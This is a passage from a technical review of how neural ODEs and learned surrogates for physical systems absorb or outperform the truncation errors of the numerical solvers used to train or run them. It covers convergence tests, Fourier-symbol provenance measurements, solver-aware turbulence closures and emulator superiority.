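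1. Train the model on states Δt apart, with the built-in scheme taking steps of Δt.
2. Run it along a held-out trajectory with h = Δt and record Error(Δt), the average distance from the held-out states.
3. Repeat with many values of h above and below Δt, adjusting each one slightly so that the steps land on times for which a held-out state exists.
4. Pass the model if Error(h) stays within a chosen margin of Error(Δt) for every h below Δt.

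They recommend repeating the test from several starting points.

The first example was the frictionless spring, with exact states 0.1 apart as data and a four-parameter linear model that can represent the law perfectly. The model trained through forward Euler, called Euler-Net, had a very low error at h = 0.1 but a much higher one at smaller and larger steps. At h = 0.01 its trajectory diverged from the true one. The size of this failure follows from the spurious damping that a model learns when it is trained through Euler on exact spring data. At h = 0.01 this model loses about 25 percent of its amplitude in every oscillation, whereas forward Euler applied to the true law with the same step gains 3 percent. RK4-Net, the same model trained through RK4, passed the test because its error fell as h shrank and then levelled off.

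The contrast held on four other systems: a pendulum swinging through large angles, the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, a pendulum written in Cartesian coordinates, and a flow with two counter-rotating vortices. The Cartesian pendulum is stiff, which means simple solvers need very small steps to remain stable. For the flow, a second network compressed each snapshot into five numbers, and the neural ODE advanced those numbers in time. After training on snapshots 0.5 apart, RK4-Net gave good flow fields at steps of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, while Euler-Net did so only at 0.5.

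A model trained with RK4 can still fail the test. On the spring, RK4-Net failed with data 0.5 apart, and a model trained through the midpoint rule passed at 0.01 but failed at 0.2. A short calculation shows that RK4 distorts the spring's learned frequency by about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at Δt = 0.1 but about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at Δt = 0.5. The larger error explains RK4-Net's failure, since it is easily visible in a well-trained linear model.

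The problem also affects methods other than neural networks. Krishnapriyan and colleagues repeated the test with SINDy, which writes x' as a weighted sum of candidate terms and uses regression to keep only a few of them. SINDy needs values of x', which users normally estimate from differences between saved states. The simplest estimate, (x_next − x)/Δt, makes the regression algebraically identical to fitting a forward Euler step. On the spring and the pendulum, this version failed with the same sharp dip at h = Δt, while a version using a fourth-order difference formula passed. This failure matters because SINDy produces an equation for people to read. When SINDy is fitted to exact spring data with the simple formula, the equation contains friction that the spring doesn't have, at least before the method discards any small terms.

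### What a pass means

Krishnapriyan and colleagues say that a pass shows only that a model has learned "some underlying continuous model of the data", which may not be the true solution. The particle task of Ott and colleagues shows that a learned model can be very different from the true one. The true equation has a resting point in each valley, but a trained network classified the particles with a field that had no resting points and pushed the classes into different regions.

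Simulated data pose a more specific difficulty, because a solver's modified equation is also a continuous model. Suppose the training data come from forward Euler with a step of 0.1, and the held-out states come from the same solver. The results for the spring then follow from the equations each learner recovers, assuming a small but ordinary training error.

| States used for training and scoring | Model | Growth rate learned | Is it the law? | Convergence test |
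|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Euler-Net | −0.04996 | No | Fails |
| Exact | RK4-Net | Below 10⁻⁷ | Very nearly | Passes |
| Forward Euler | Euler-Net | 0 | Yes | Fails |
| Forward Euler | RK4-Net | +0.04975 | No | Passes |

The model in the third row has the right equation. As h shrinks, its trajectory approaches the true circle and so moves away from the solver's outward spiral. The model in the fourth row has learned the spiral and follows it at any small step. Scoring against a reference solution corrects the result for the third model but doesn't reveal the fourth model's mistake, because the test compares each model's error at h with its error at Δt, and for the fourth model the two are equally large. The analyst also has to look at the size of the error.

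In the original experiments, Krishnapriyan and colleagues took their data from exact formulas or, for the predator-prey system, from RK4 with a step a thousand times smaller than Δt. The failures they observed therefore come from the learner's scheme, and their study did not test whether a network picks up errors from a solver.

The test also becomes stricter as training improves. For the equation x' = λx, Krishnapriyan and colleagues show that Error(Δt) depends only on the ordinary training error, because the scheme's distortion cancels at that step. As h goes to 0, the distortion reappears and adds a term proportional to Δt^p, where p is the order of the scheme, so the gap between the two errors is a useful estimate of the distortion. But a model with no training error would fail the test with Euler, midpoint or RK4, and a sufficiently inaccurate Euler-Net would pass because its training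 error would hide the distortion.

### Better learners since 2025

Krishnapriyan and colleagues suggested raising the order of the training scheme until the model passes. Lu and Tsai (2025) warn in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* that this doesn't always work. They trained a network through RK4 on samples from a damped pendulum. The network fitted the samples well, but when they solved the learned equation accurately, the swings grew instead of shrinking.

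Lu and Tsai explain this using the scheme's stability region, the set of values of λh for which the computed solution of x' = λx does not grow. If a model perfectly fits data that never grow, its learned value of λh must lie inside this region. For RK4 and backward Euler, the region includes some values for which the exact solution grows, so the fitted points can decay while the learned equation describes growth. The implicit midpoint rule's region contains no such values. They therefore recommend that rule when nothing is known about the system except that its law does not change with time.

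How much this matters depends on the time step. For the frictionless spring, RK4 gives a spurious growth rate of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁸ when the data points are 0.1 apart and 2 × 10⁻⁴ when they are 0.5 apart. Both rates have the wrong sign, but the first would be too small to notice in any ordinary run, while the second would make a very lightly damped oscillator's swings grow instead of shrink.

Chaotic systems are harder to judge because even a good model soon diverges from the true trajectory. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) therefore compares long-run statistics. The study trained neural ODEs through an adaptive fifth-order solver on data with 5 percent noise, then ran them with four other solvers for about 20 Lyapunov times (a small error grows about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time). The standard model's statistics changed with the solver. A version with an extra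 training term, which checks the equation in integrated form, reproduced the reference statistics under every solver. Some of the test solvers, such as forward Euler, were cruder than the training solver, so their own errors could explain part of the change in the standard model's statistics. They are less likely to explain all of it, because the second model succeeded with the same solvers.

In the most recent repeat of the convergence test, Farenga and Manzoni (2026, *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*) ran learned models of a spinning rigid body, an oscillator that settles into a steady cycle, and a self-propelled particle. They used schemes of order 1, 2 and 4 with steps down to 10⁻⁴, and as a control ran the true law through the same schemes and steps. Models trained through forward Euler were accurate only when run with Euler at the training step. Higher-order schemes did not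 help, and neither did training on longer rollouts.

The proposed alternative, Velocity Matching, trains models without an integrator. It joins consecutive saved states with a straight line, picks a random point on the line, and trains the network's output there to equal the line's slope. At large time steps, the models had the same error as the true law integrated with the same scheme. At small steps, their error levelled off at a value that did not depend on the scheme. This comparison is stronger evidence than an ordinary pass, but it requires knowing the true law. Over long runs, Euler-trained models of the rigid body lost energy, and those of the chaotic Lorenz system, with states 0.02 apart, settled onto a fixed point. Velocity Matching avoided both errors.

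An earlier benchmark had a similar result. In *An Extensible Benchmark Suite for Learning to Simulate Physical Systems*, Otness, Bruna and colleagues (2021) trained networks directly on rates of change supplied by the simulation. Changing the integrator after training made little difference on most systems. The exception was a fluid flow for which they had only approximate rates of change, where higher-order integrators gave somewhat larger errors.

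For the spring, the best linear fit under Velocity Matching to exact states a time h apart has no damping and a frequency of 3 sin h / (h(2 + cos h)), which is 0.9999994 for h = 0.1. With forward Euler states at the same step, the fit has a growth rate of 0.0498, almost exactly that of the solver's modified equation, so the solver's error remains in the fit.

### Networks with no step to change

Many surrogates cannot be given the convergence test. Legaard, Schranz and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Neural Network-Based Models for Simulating Dynamical Systems*, call the simplest kind a direct time-stepper. Its formula, x_new = N(x), does not include the time step h, so the network can predict the state only at whole multiples of the saving interval.

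A common variant predicts the change in state, x_new = x + N(x). One could divide its output by Δt, treat the result as a velocity and take smaller steps. But Farenga and Manzoni point out that training such a network one step ahead amounts to fitting the average velocity between saved states, as Euler-Net does. The network would therefore probably fail for the same reason as Euler-Net, whether or not it had also learned the solver's errors.

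Other surrogates take the step size h as an extra input. According to *Exponential-Nemytskii Neural Operators* (2026), these models can in principle run at any step size, but their response to it comes entirely from training. Varying h therefore tests how well the network interpolates between the time intervals in its training data, and very small steps may fall outside that range. *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026) sets a lower limit on the step, equal to the time resolution of the training data, on the grounds that the model cannot meaningfully resolve anything faster. Such a model cannot be tested in the limit h → 0, which the convergence test requires.

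## Experiments that change only the numerical scheme

An experimenter can vary the solver that produced a surrogate's training data even if the surrogate has no inner time step. Patel trained identical networks on the output of different schemes for the same law, keeping the grid, time step and starting states the same, and measured whether each network had learned the errors of the scheme it was trained on. Mohan and colleagues ran a related experiment on models in which a network supplies one term of an otherwise known equation. Other researchers deliberately train networks to learn a solver's errors, and their results show what happens when such a network is used with a different solver.

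### The Fourier symbol

Any profile on a periodic grid is a sum of sine waves. A linear time step that applies the same formula at every grid point can only scale and shift each wave, without mixing them. A single complex number, the wave's Fourier symbol G, describes both changes. Its magnitude is the factor that multiplies the wave's height, and its angle is the shift, where a full turn means one wavelength.

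Let φ be the phase difference between neighbouring grid points, so that φ = 2πk/N for a wave with k crests on N cells, and let σ again be the fraction of a cell that the wave crosses in one solver step. For the advection equation, the symbols are

G_law = e^(−iσφ),

G_upwind = 1 − σ + σ e^(−iφ),

G_CN = (1 − ia/2) / (1 + ia/2), with a = σ sin φ,

where CN stands for Crank–Nicolson. The law's symbol has magnitude 1. At σ = 1/2 the upwind symbol equals e^(−iφ/2) cos(φ/2), which has exactly the right angle but too small a magnitude. The Crank–Nicolson symbol always has magnitude 1, so its whole error is in the angle.

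The table follows a wave with 16 crests on 64 cells, for which φ is a quarter-turn, at σ = 1/2.

| | Height factor per step | Turn per step | Height after ten steps | Position after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 45° | 100% | Correct |
| Upwind | 0.707 | 45° | 3% | Correct |
| Crank–Nicolson | 1 | 28° | 100% | 169° behind |

After ten steps, upwind has almost erased the wave. Crank–Nicolson has kept the wave's height, but the crests are nearly where the troughs should be. Most of this lag comes from the centred difference in space. The lecture notes *Group velocity and dispersion* give the wave speed under centred differences with exact time-stepping as c sin φ/φ, or 0.64c for this wave. The Crank–Nicolson time step lowers it to 0.62c. The shortest wave on the grid, two cells long, doesn't move because the two neighbours of any point have equal values, so the computed slope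 is zero.

To measure a network's symbol, Patel applies the network once to a cosine wave of height 0.01 and divides the output's Fourier coefficient at that wavelength by the input's. This takes one forward pass per wavelength and no access to the network's weights. The wave has to be small because the network is nonlinear, so the ratio is independent of height only for small waves. Between heights of 0.0001 and 0.1, the ratio varied by at most 1 percent. When Patel applied the procedure to the solvers, the results matched the formulas above to within rounding error.

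The measurement comes from *Spectral Audit of In-Context Operator Networks* (Gao, Yang and Karniadakis, 2026), which tested networks that infer an equation's behaviour from examples supplied with each query. The networks showed the expected phase rotation for advection and the expected damping for Burgers' equation. But the paper compared them only with the physics. That comparison measures a network's error but doesn't show whether the error came from the training solver, so Patel added the scheme's symbol as a second reference.

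### The provenance coefficient

For each wavelength, the law, the scheme and the network are three points in the complex plane. Patel's provenance coefficient α gives the network's position along the straight line from the law to the scheme:

α = Re[(G_network − G_law)(G_scheme − G_law)*] / |G_scheme − G_law|²,

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. A network that matches the scheme has α = 1, and one that matches the law has α = 0.

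The coefficient ignores any displacement at right angles to the line. If a network reduces the height of the quarter-turn wave exactly as upwind does, but also shifts the wave in a way that neither upwind nor the law would, its α can still be 1. Patel therefore defines a residual, the distance from the network's point to the nearest point on the line. α is informative only when this residual is small, and even then α = 0 means only that the network doesn't have the error of one scheme.

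Patel associates negative values of α with surrogates that are more accurate than their solver, and Köhler shows that this accuracy is possible. But under the formula, any α between −1 and 1 puts the network closer to the law than the scheme is, if the residual is zero.

### Separating the solver's damping from the network's

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit slowly varying functions first. A network that has not fully learned the short waves usually makes their amplitude too low, as a dissipative scheme does. Suppose a network has learned the law except that it shrinks the quarter-turn wave by 10 percent at each step. Its α is 0.34 when measured against upwind, although it has learned nothing from upwind, but only 0.05 against Crank–Nicolson, because Crank–Nicolson's error is almost entirely in the angle.

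Patel trains the same network twice, once on upwind data and once on Crank–Nicolson data, and subtracts one measured symbol from the other. The architecture, random seeds, training schedule and input profiles are identical in both runs. If the networks differ from the law only through their own smoothing, the result should be close to zero. If each network copies its scheme perfectly, the result should equal G_upwind − G_CN, which Patel calculates in advance and calls the full-imitation ceiling.

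The subtraction removes spectral bias only if the bias is the same in both runs. Patel acknowledges that this is only approximately true, since the two datasets contain different amounts of short-wave detail and training may therefore proceed differently on each.

### Results for the advection equation

Patel used 64 cells, σ = 1/2 and 4,000 pairs of states, each a random profile and the same profile one step later. The profiles contained waves of every length at about equal strength. A third dataset used the exact solution instead of a scheme. The first architecture was a convolutional network, which computes each new value from the old values up to ten cells away on either side. The second was a Fourier neural operator, which adjusts the Fourier coefficients of the whole profile and so has no such limit on distance.

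The table gives averages over the shorter half of the wavelengths, those with 16 to 31 crests, and over three random seeds. The phase lag is in radians per step.

| Training data | Network | Height factor, learned | Height factor, in the data | Phase lag, learned | Phase lag, in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | Convolutional | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Upwind | Fourier | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.004 | 0 |
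| Crank–Nicolson | Convolutional | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Crank–Nicolson | Fourier | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Exact | Convolutional | 0.987 | 1 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Exact | Fourier | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |

All four networks trained on a scheme had α within 0.001 of 1. The differences between the paired networks were more than 99.8 percent as large as they would be if each network fully imitated its scheme, in both the damping and delay directions. When Patel deliberately used weaker networks, with fewer internal units and less training, the difference hardly changed.

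The Fourier network learned the solver when trained on solver data. This was not because it couldn't represent the exact law, which it learned almost perfectly from exact data, with a mean squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. The convolutional network, however, might have copied the schemes merely because it could not represent the law. Moving a profile by half a cell without changing its shape requires information from every grid point, so a convolutional network with limited reach can't do it exactly. Upwind needs only two points, and although Crank–Nicolson in principle uses them all, their influence falls about eightfold with each cell of distance.

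A software fault almost reversed this finding. One computing backend returned wrong gradients for complex numbers, so Patel's first Fourier networks failed to train. If Patel had measured the symbols of those networks, the results would have suggested that Fourier networks don't copy their solver.

The result follows largely from how closely the networks fitted their data. On the upwind dataset, a network that applied the law perfectly would have had a mean squared error of about 0.11, whereas the trained convolutional network reached 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Because every wavelength was well represented in training, a network with an error that small must have a symbol close to upwind's. The experiment shows that a network follows its data when the data clearly distinguish the scheme from the law. It doesn't show what happens when the solver's error is smaller than the network's fitting error, as it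 may be for long waves on a fine grid.

### Burgers' equation

Patel repeated the comparison on a forced Burgers' equation, with three solvers that differed only in how they computed the advection term. One used upwind differences and another centred differences. The third, a more accurate spectral solver that computes slopes from the Fourier coefficients, served as the reference. A nonlinear step mixes waves of different lengths, so no single symbol describes it, and Patel instead compared the short-wave energy after one network prediction, which covered 15 solver steps, with the short-wave energy after the same interval under each solver.

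Distance here is the average difference in the logarithm of the energy. The upwind-trained network was 0.564 from its own solver and 3.02 from the reference, a ratio of 5.4. The network trained on centred differences was 0.127 from its own solver and 3.40 from the reference, a ratio of 26.8. These short waves contain only about one part in a million to one part in 80,000 of the flow's energy, depending on the solver. The ratios therefore show that the networks reproduced even faint traces of the scheme, but not that those traces would matter to a user.

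A second measure, which applies α to the whole flow field, avoids this problem. On states from each network's own solver, it was 1.03 for the upwind network and 0.95 for the centred-difference network. On states from the reference solver, both values rose to about 2.8, so the networks departed from the reference almost three times as far as their solvers did. Patel interprets this as extrapolation beyond the training states. The networks still erred in the direction of their schemes but no longer copied them accurately.

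The differences between schemes disappeared in long rollouts. All three networks, including the one trained on the reference solver, lost short-wave energy until their spectra fell below those of every solver. A surrogate that becomes too smooth over a long run has therefore not necessarily learned a dissipative scheme.

### Retraining on exact data

Patel also fine-tuned the convolutional networks trained on solver data, using small sets of exact data. With 25 exact samples, α fell from 1.000 to 0.008 for the upwind network and to −0.021 for the Crank–Nicolson network. It stayed near zero with larger sets, up to 4,000 samples. The upwind network's error against the exact solution fell from 0.11 to 0.0035 and no further, which is about the lowest error this architecture reached when trained on exact data from the start.

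Twenty-five samples are enough because the task is simple. A linear rule that treats all grid points alike and uses ten cells on each side has only 21 unknown weights, and 25 samples on a 64-cell grid provide 1,600 output values. A turbulent flow would probably need many more samples, and Patel doesn't offer 25 as a general figure.

All of these tests were in one dimension with periodic boundaries, and used two architectures and three random seeds. Choosing σ = 1/2 also made the two schemes easier to tell apart, because upwind's error is pure damping only at that value. At other values upwind also shifts the waves, so the two schemes' errors overlap.

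### A network that supplies one missing term

Mohan and colleagues studied models in which a conventional numerical scheme computes the known terms of an equation and a network supplies the rest. When that scheme matches the one used to generate the data, some of the errors cancel, as the theory for Euler learners predicts.

The first test used Burgers' equation, u_t = −u u_x + ν u_xx. The network had to learn the diffusion term, ν u_xx. The solver that produced the data used first-order backward differences for advection and sixth-order central differences for diffusion. One model used the same backward differences for advection, while the other used sixth-order central differences. Everything else was the same, including the small fully connected network.

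The training data came from a single run of 50 saved time steps, starting from a step with height 2 on the left half of the domain and 0 on the right. Mohan and colleagues tested both models on steps of height 3 to 15. The matched model put the moving front in the wrong place but kept most of the front's shape, and its error grew with step height. The mismatched model produced ripples even at the training height. At height 10 the ripples covered the whole domain, and at height 13 the computation broke down.

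Mohan and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned truncation errors from the data. They argue that such models extrapolate well only when the scheme in the model matches the one that generated the data. This is plausible because the numerical errors on their grid were large. The leading error of a backward difference in this equation is a diffusion term with coefficient uΔx/2. Forward Euler cancelled part of this term in the upwind example, but the time integrator used here was too accurate to do so. With 100 cells on a domain of length 2π, the coefficient is 0.063 where u = 2, twice the physical viscosity of 0.03. Where u = 10, it is 0.31, ten times the viscosity.

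The matched model's backward differences supply this extra diffusion in the right amount at every height. Its network has to add only 0.03, and an error in this contribution matters less as the step gets higher. To reproduce the data, the mismatched model's network must supply both the physical and the numerical diffusion, and must increase the numerical part with height, although it was trained on only one height. The scoring also favours the matched model, because the test data came from the same solver.

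The ripples could also come from the central differences, which often produce them near steep fronts without any neural network. For the second-order version, the usual rule is that ripples can appear when uΔx/ν exceeds 2. Here it is 4.2 at height 2 and 21 at height 10. The sixth-order version adds no damping either, so a network that had learned the physical viscosity perfectly could still have given a rippled solution. If the network had also learned the solver's numerical diffusion, the total diffusion at u = 2 would be 0.093 and the ratio would fall to 1.4. The ripples at the training height may therefore mean that the network supplied too little diffusion, not that it had learned the solver's excess.

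Mohan and colleagues report checking that none of their combinations of schemes was intrinsically unstable, and they attribute the remaining differences to training. That check makes it less likely that the scheme alone caused the breakdown at height 13. The scheme alone could still explain the ripples, because a stable scheme can produce them. A run of the sixth-order scheme with the true diffusion term and no network would show how much of the rippling comes from the scheme, but they don't present one. Comparing the learned term with the physical diffusion, or with the sum of physical and numerical diffusion, would test their claim directly, but they don't do this either.

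The single training run is another weakness. Both models were tested at up to seven times the height they had seen, and a network of this kind would probably extrapolate badly even from perfect data. Mohan and colleagues attribute even the matched model's growing error to truncation terms specific to the training run. They chose to use one run because several would obscure the effect of any one starting state, and they point out that computationally demanding simulations often provide only a few runs. But without a comparison model trained on nearly exact data, the experiment can't separate truncation error from ordinary failure to extrapolate.

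### Waves in the Korteweg–de Vries equation

The second test used a version of the Korteweg–de Vries equation for tsunamis near the equator:

u_t = (ω₀ − (3/2)u) u_x − (1/6) u_xxx.

The constant ω₀ represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The network learned the first term on the right, and the model computed the third derivative with either second-order or sixth-order central differences. According to the main text, the data came from second-order differences, but the methods appendix describes them as high-order. If the appendix is correct, the labels "matched" and "mismatched" may be reversed.

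Training again used one run, this time of 100 steps, and scored only the final state. The starting profile was a sine wave with amplitude 5 and a parameter c = 2.5. The tests used seven other values of c between 1.5 and 5. Mohan and colleagues call c the wave speed, but in their formula it also sets the wavelength. Exactly one wavelength fits the domain at c = 2.5, but none of the test values gives a whole number of wavelengths. If the boundaries are periodic, as the grid suggests, the test profiles have a jump or a kink at the boundary that the training profile lacks.

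Both models followed the training run fairly well, though the sixth-order one produced some false ripples. On the test runs, the sixth-order model had consistently larger errors. Central differences at a steep front are a weaker explanation here, because both models used central differences and the starting waves were smooth. The second test is therefore better evidence that a mismatch matters in itself, though it is uncertain which model was matched.

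### Eigenvalues as a warning sign

Mohan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict these failures. For each model they computed the Jacobian, the matrix that shows how a small change in the current state alters a later state. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. In the one-step Jacobian, a disturbance grows if its eigenvalue has magnitude above 1.

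In the Burgers test at the training height, the matched model's largest eigenvalue stayed near 1 throughout the run, while the mismatched model's rose above 1 after about 15 to 20 of the 50 steps. At height 10, both models had eigenvalues above 1, and the mismatched model's largest grew to more than twice the matched model's. For the tsunami equation, the eigenvalues measure growth over all 100 steps together, where a value above 1 doesn't by itself indicate instability. At the training value of c, the largest eigenvalue was about 20 for the matched model and 60 for the mismatched one. These rose to about 25 and 100 at c = 4.5, and the mismatched model's reached about 300 at c = 5.

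Users could use these figures to detect a fragile model before it makes a bad prediction. The figures don't identify the cause, because the Jacobian describes the scheme and the network together. A central scheme with too little diffusion could have similar eigenvalues whether or not the network had learned any truncation error. The experiments show that changing the scheme for the known terms can ruin a model trained on the same data, but they don't show what the network had learned.

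### Networks trained to correct a solver

Researchers train some networks specifically to learn solver error. A coarse simulation takes little compute but is inaccurate, so the network is trained to correct its result after each step. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (Um et al., 2020) took its target states from simulations on a grid four times finer, usually with the same numerical method, and compared several ways of training the correction. In the simplest, the network learned from stored runs of the uncorrected coarse solver. In another, the solver and network alternated for up to 128 steps during training, so the network also learned how its corrections affected later states.

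The table gives the average error in velocity relative to the fine simulation.

| Flow | Coarse solver alone | Network trained on stored runs | Network trained with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake behind a cylinder | 0.146 | 0.049 | 0.013 |
| Flow driven by buoyancy | 1.590 | 1.080 | 0.620 |
| Burgers' equation with random forcing | 0.248 | 0.159 | 0.158 |
| Three-dimensional wake | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.130 |

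For the cylinder wake, the best network removed about nine tenths of the error. Training with the solver made no difference for the randomly forced flow, where the network could not anticipate the forcing. The improvements show that solver errors are regular enough for a network to learn, even in flows where no formula for the errors is known. But the target is still another simulation. If the scheme is first-order, a grid four times finer has about a quarter of the truncation error, which would remain even after a perfect correction.

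Othmane and Flaßkamp (2025), in *Neural network-enhanced integrators for simulating ordinary differential equations*, apply the same idea to Runge–Kutta schemes. Their network learns the difference between one step of the scheme and the exact solution, divided by h^(p+1), where h is the step size and p is the scheme's order. The program multiplies the network's output by h^(p+1) and adds the result to each step. To guard against bad corrections in states unlike the training data, they also built a version that compares schemes of different order as it runs. They guarantee that this version does at least as well as a classical scheme the user chooses.

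The frictionless spring shows why such a correction is specific to one scheme. With h = 0.1, forward Euler increases the amplitude by 0.5 percent per step, and a perfect correction removes this growth. If a programmer then replaces forward Euler with Heun's method, a second-order scheme, but keeps the network, the correction becomes harmful. Heun's method alone increases the amplitude by only about 0.001 percent per step. With the old correction added, the spring loses about 0.5 percent of its amplitude per step and has only 61 percent left after 100 steps. The more accurate scheme gives a much worse result because the network is still correcting forward Euler's error.

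### Moving a turbulence model to another solver

The same problem arises with learned subgrid models, which fluid researchers call closures. *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (2021) notes that a learned correction to a coarse flow simulation generalises the usual closure and can in principle also account for discretization error. Such a network may represent the effect of small eddies, the errors of the coarse scheme, or both.

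Suriyanarayanan, Chakraborty and Maulik (2026), in *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*, measured how much this matters. They ran a coarse simulation with a standard subgrid formula and nudged it, adding a force that continually pulled it towards a much finer simulation. They recorded the mismatch that set this force and trained a network to predict it from the coarse state. In later runs, the network's prediction replaced the nudging, so the fine simulation was no longer needed. The nudging force compensates for every difference between the two simulations, including the missing eddies and the coarse scheme's errors.

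A network was trained to correct simulations of two-dimensional turbulence that used the Van Leer scheme, which damps the flow mainly where gradients are steep. It worked well with that scheme. When the solver was switched to first-order upwind, which damps more, the correction was too weak and the flow had too little energy. With second-order central differences, which damp much less, the correction was too strong and the flow gained too much energy. Both errors are in the direction one would expect if the network had learned to offset Van Leer's numerical dissipation.

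Next they trained one network on both Van Leer and upwind data, with an extra input that identifies the scheme. This input rescales and shifts the network's internal signals, while the remaining weights are the same for both schemes. The energy error was 8.6 percent with Van Leer and 9.4 percent with upwind, compared with 57 percent for the standard subgrid formula alone and 23 percent for a version that adjusts to the flow. In three dimensions, a network trained on second-, fourth- and sixth-order central schemes had an energy error of at most 1 percent with each scheme.

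They also checked what the extra input had changed. They gave the network the same flow state with two scheme labels and subtracted one correction from the other. They then computed the advection term for that state with both schemes and subtracted those results. The two differences had similar patterns in space and across wavelengths, which supports the view that the network had learned part of each scheme's error. The differences matched less well for the fourth- and sixth-order schemes, whose corrections are nearly the same. Like Patel's paired networks, this comparison changes only the scheme, but it has no exact symbol as a reference.

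Giving the network a label for the scheme didn't help with schemes outside the training set. When Suriyanarayanan and colleagues ran the two-dimensional network with central differences under the upwind label, the energy rose to about 100 times the correct value. In three dimensions, with a strongly dissipative scheme called WENO, the corrections were too weak under every existing label. Chakraborty, Zhang and Barwey (2024), in *A note on the error analysis of data-driven closure models*, derived a bound showing that the error from a single step can grow exponentially with the length of the run, which helps explain how such errors can become so large.

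To recalibrate the network, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues froze the shared weights and trained only a new set of scheme-specific parameters, about 1 to 2 percent of the total, with 12.5 percent of the original amount of data. The two-dimensional flow then had nearly the right energy, and the three-dimensional flow recovered most of its missing energy. The shared weights therefore seem to contain information useful for several schemes, such as the effect of the missing eddies. But Suriyanarayanan and colleagues say they can't yet separate this information cleanly from the numerical errors.

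Another approach is to leave the solver out of training. *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) describes a closure for time-averaged flow around blunt objects. Training fits the closure to data and penalises violations of the averaged flow equations. The closure worked in an independent solver, which the study attributes to the penalty because fitting the data alone was not enough. Training this way should not make the closure offset any particular scheme's errors, so the new solver's truncation error remains in the result.

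## Experiments in which networks beat the solver that trained them

A network trained only on a solver's output can become more accurate than that solver, although Patel's networks copied theirs almost perfectly. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) proved this for small linear models and observed it in neural networks trained on the advection and Burgers equations without any accurate data. They call the effect emulator superiority, using "emulator" to mean a surrogate. Koehler later wrote the dissertation on simulators and emulators, under the spelling Köhler.

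### The superiority ratio

To measure the effect, Koehler and Thuerey start the surrogate, the solver that trained it and a more accurate reference from the same states. After t steps they compute

superiority ratio = (average distance of the surrogate from the reference) / (average distance of the solver from the reference).

A ratio below 1 means the surrogate is closer to the reference than its training solver is. A perfect copy of the solver would have a ratio of 1 at every step.

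They distinguish two kinds of superiority. In state-space superiority, the ratio is below 1 at the first step, on states unlike those in the training data. In autoregressive superiority, the ratio is 1 or more at the first step and falls below 1 later in the rollout. This can happen even on states like those in the training data.

### A diffusion calculation

Koehler and Thuerey analysed a model with one adjustable weight, trained on an implicit solver for the diffusion equation, u_t = ν u_xx. The numbers below are a new calculation from their formulas, not results from their paper.

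Let φ now stand for one divided by the wavelength in grid cells, so that a wave eight cells long has φ = 1/8, and let γ = 2νΔt/Δx². In one step, the height of a wave changes by these factors:

law: exp(−2π²γφ²)

solver: 1 / (1 + γ(1 − cos 2πφ))

model: 1 − θ(1 − cos 2πφ)

The solver uses backward Euler in time and central differences in space. The model updates each value by adding θ/2 times the difference between the sum of its two neighbours and twice the value. With θ = γ, this is the forward Euler scheme, but training can produce a different θ.

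Suppose γ = 0.5 and the training data contain only waves eight cells long. The solver multiplies these waves by 0.872, and the model matches it exactly when θ = 0.436. The table shows what happens at other wavelengths.

| Wavelength in cells | Law | Solver | Model | Superiority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.967 | 4.0 |
| 8 (training) | 0.857 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.564 | 0.19 |
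| 2.67 | 0.250 | 0.540 | 0.255 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.128 | 0.10 |

The model's error is about a fifth of the solver's on waves four cells long. On waves longer than those in the training data, its error is larger than the solver's, and at 16 cells it is four times as large. Koehler and Thuerey call an advantage on shorter waves "forward superiority."

The gain comes from the model's restricted form. The solver damps short waves far too weakly because its factor levels off and cannot fall below 0.5 for this γ. The model's factor falls linearly with 1 − cos 2πφ, so no θ can make it level off. Once the model matches the solver at one wavelength, it must differ from it at the others, and at short wavelengths this difference brings it closer to the law. A model with a separate weight for every wavelength, trained on all of them, would reproduce the solver exactly.

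The training waves matter as much as the model's form. If the training profiles contain every wavelength at equal strength, the best single weight is 0.276. The model then multiplies the four-cell wave by 0.724, which is further from the law than the solver's 0.667. The ratio of the model's error to the solver's rises from 0.19 to 1.45.

Penalising the network for violating the solver's discretised equation, instead of training it on the solver's output, would not help here. Koehler and Thuerey prove that with a single training wave, both methods produce the same weights.

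For the Poisson equation −u_xx = f, they also found superiority on waves longer, rather than shorter, than the training waves. This equation does not involve time and gives, for instance, the shape u of a stretched string under a load f. Their solver repeatedly improves a guess and stops early. Each iteration multiplies the remaining error by cos 2πφ, which is zero for a four-cell wave, so the solver converges on that wave after one iteration. For a 16-cell wave, 45 percent of this error is left after ten iterations. If a one-weight model is fitted to the four-cell wave alone, the formulas give a weight of exactly 1, the correct value for central differences. On the 16-cell wave, the model's answer is then 1.3 percent too high, while the solver's is 45 percent too low.

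### Travelling waves

For the advection equation, Koehler and Thuerey again began with a linear model, with two weights, and trained it on an implicit upwind solver. The model beat the solver on waves shorter than its training waves when the wave moved far enough per step for the solver's errors to be large. When they trained it on the explicit upwind scheme instead, it recovered that scheme exactly because the two have the same form, so the ratio was 1 everywhere.

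Adding shorter waves to the training data gradually removed the advantage. They tested the linear model on a wave with five crests in the domain:

| Crests in the training waves | Ratio at the first step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.72 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 7 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 20 | 2.30 |

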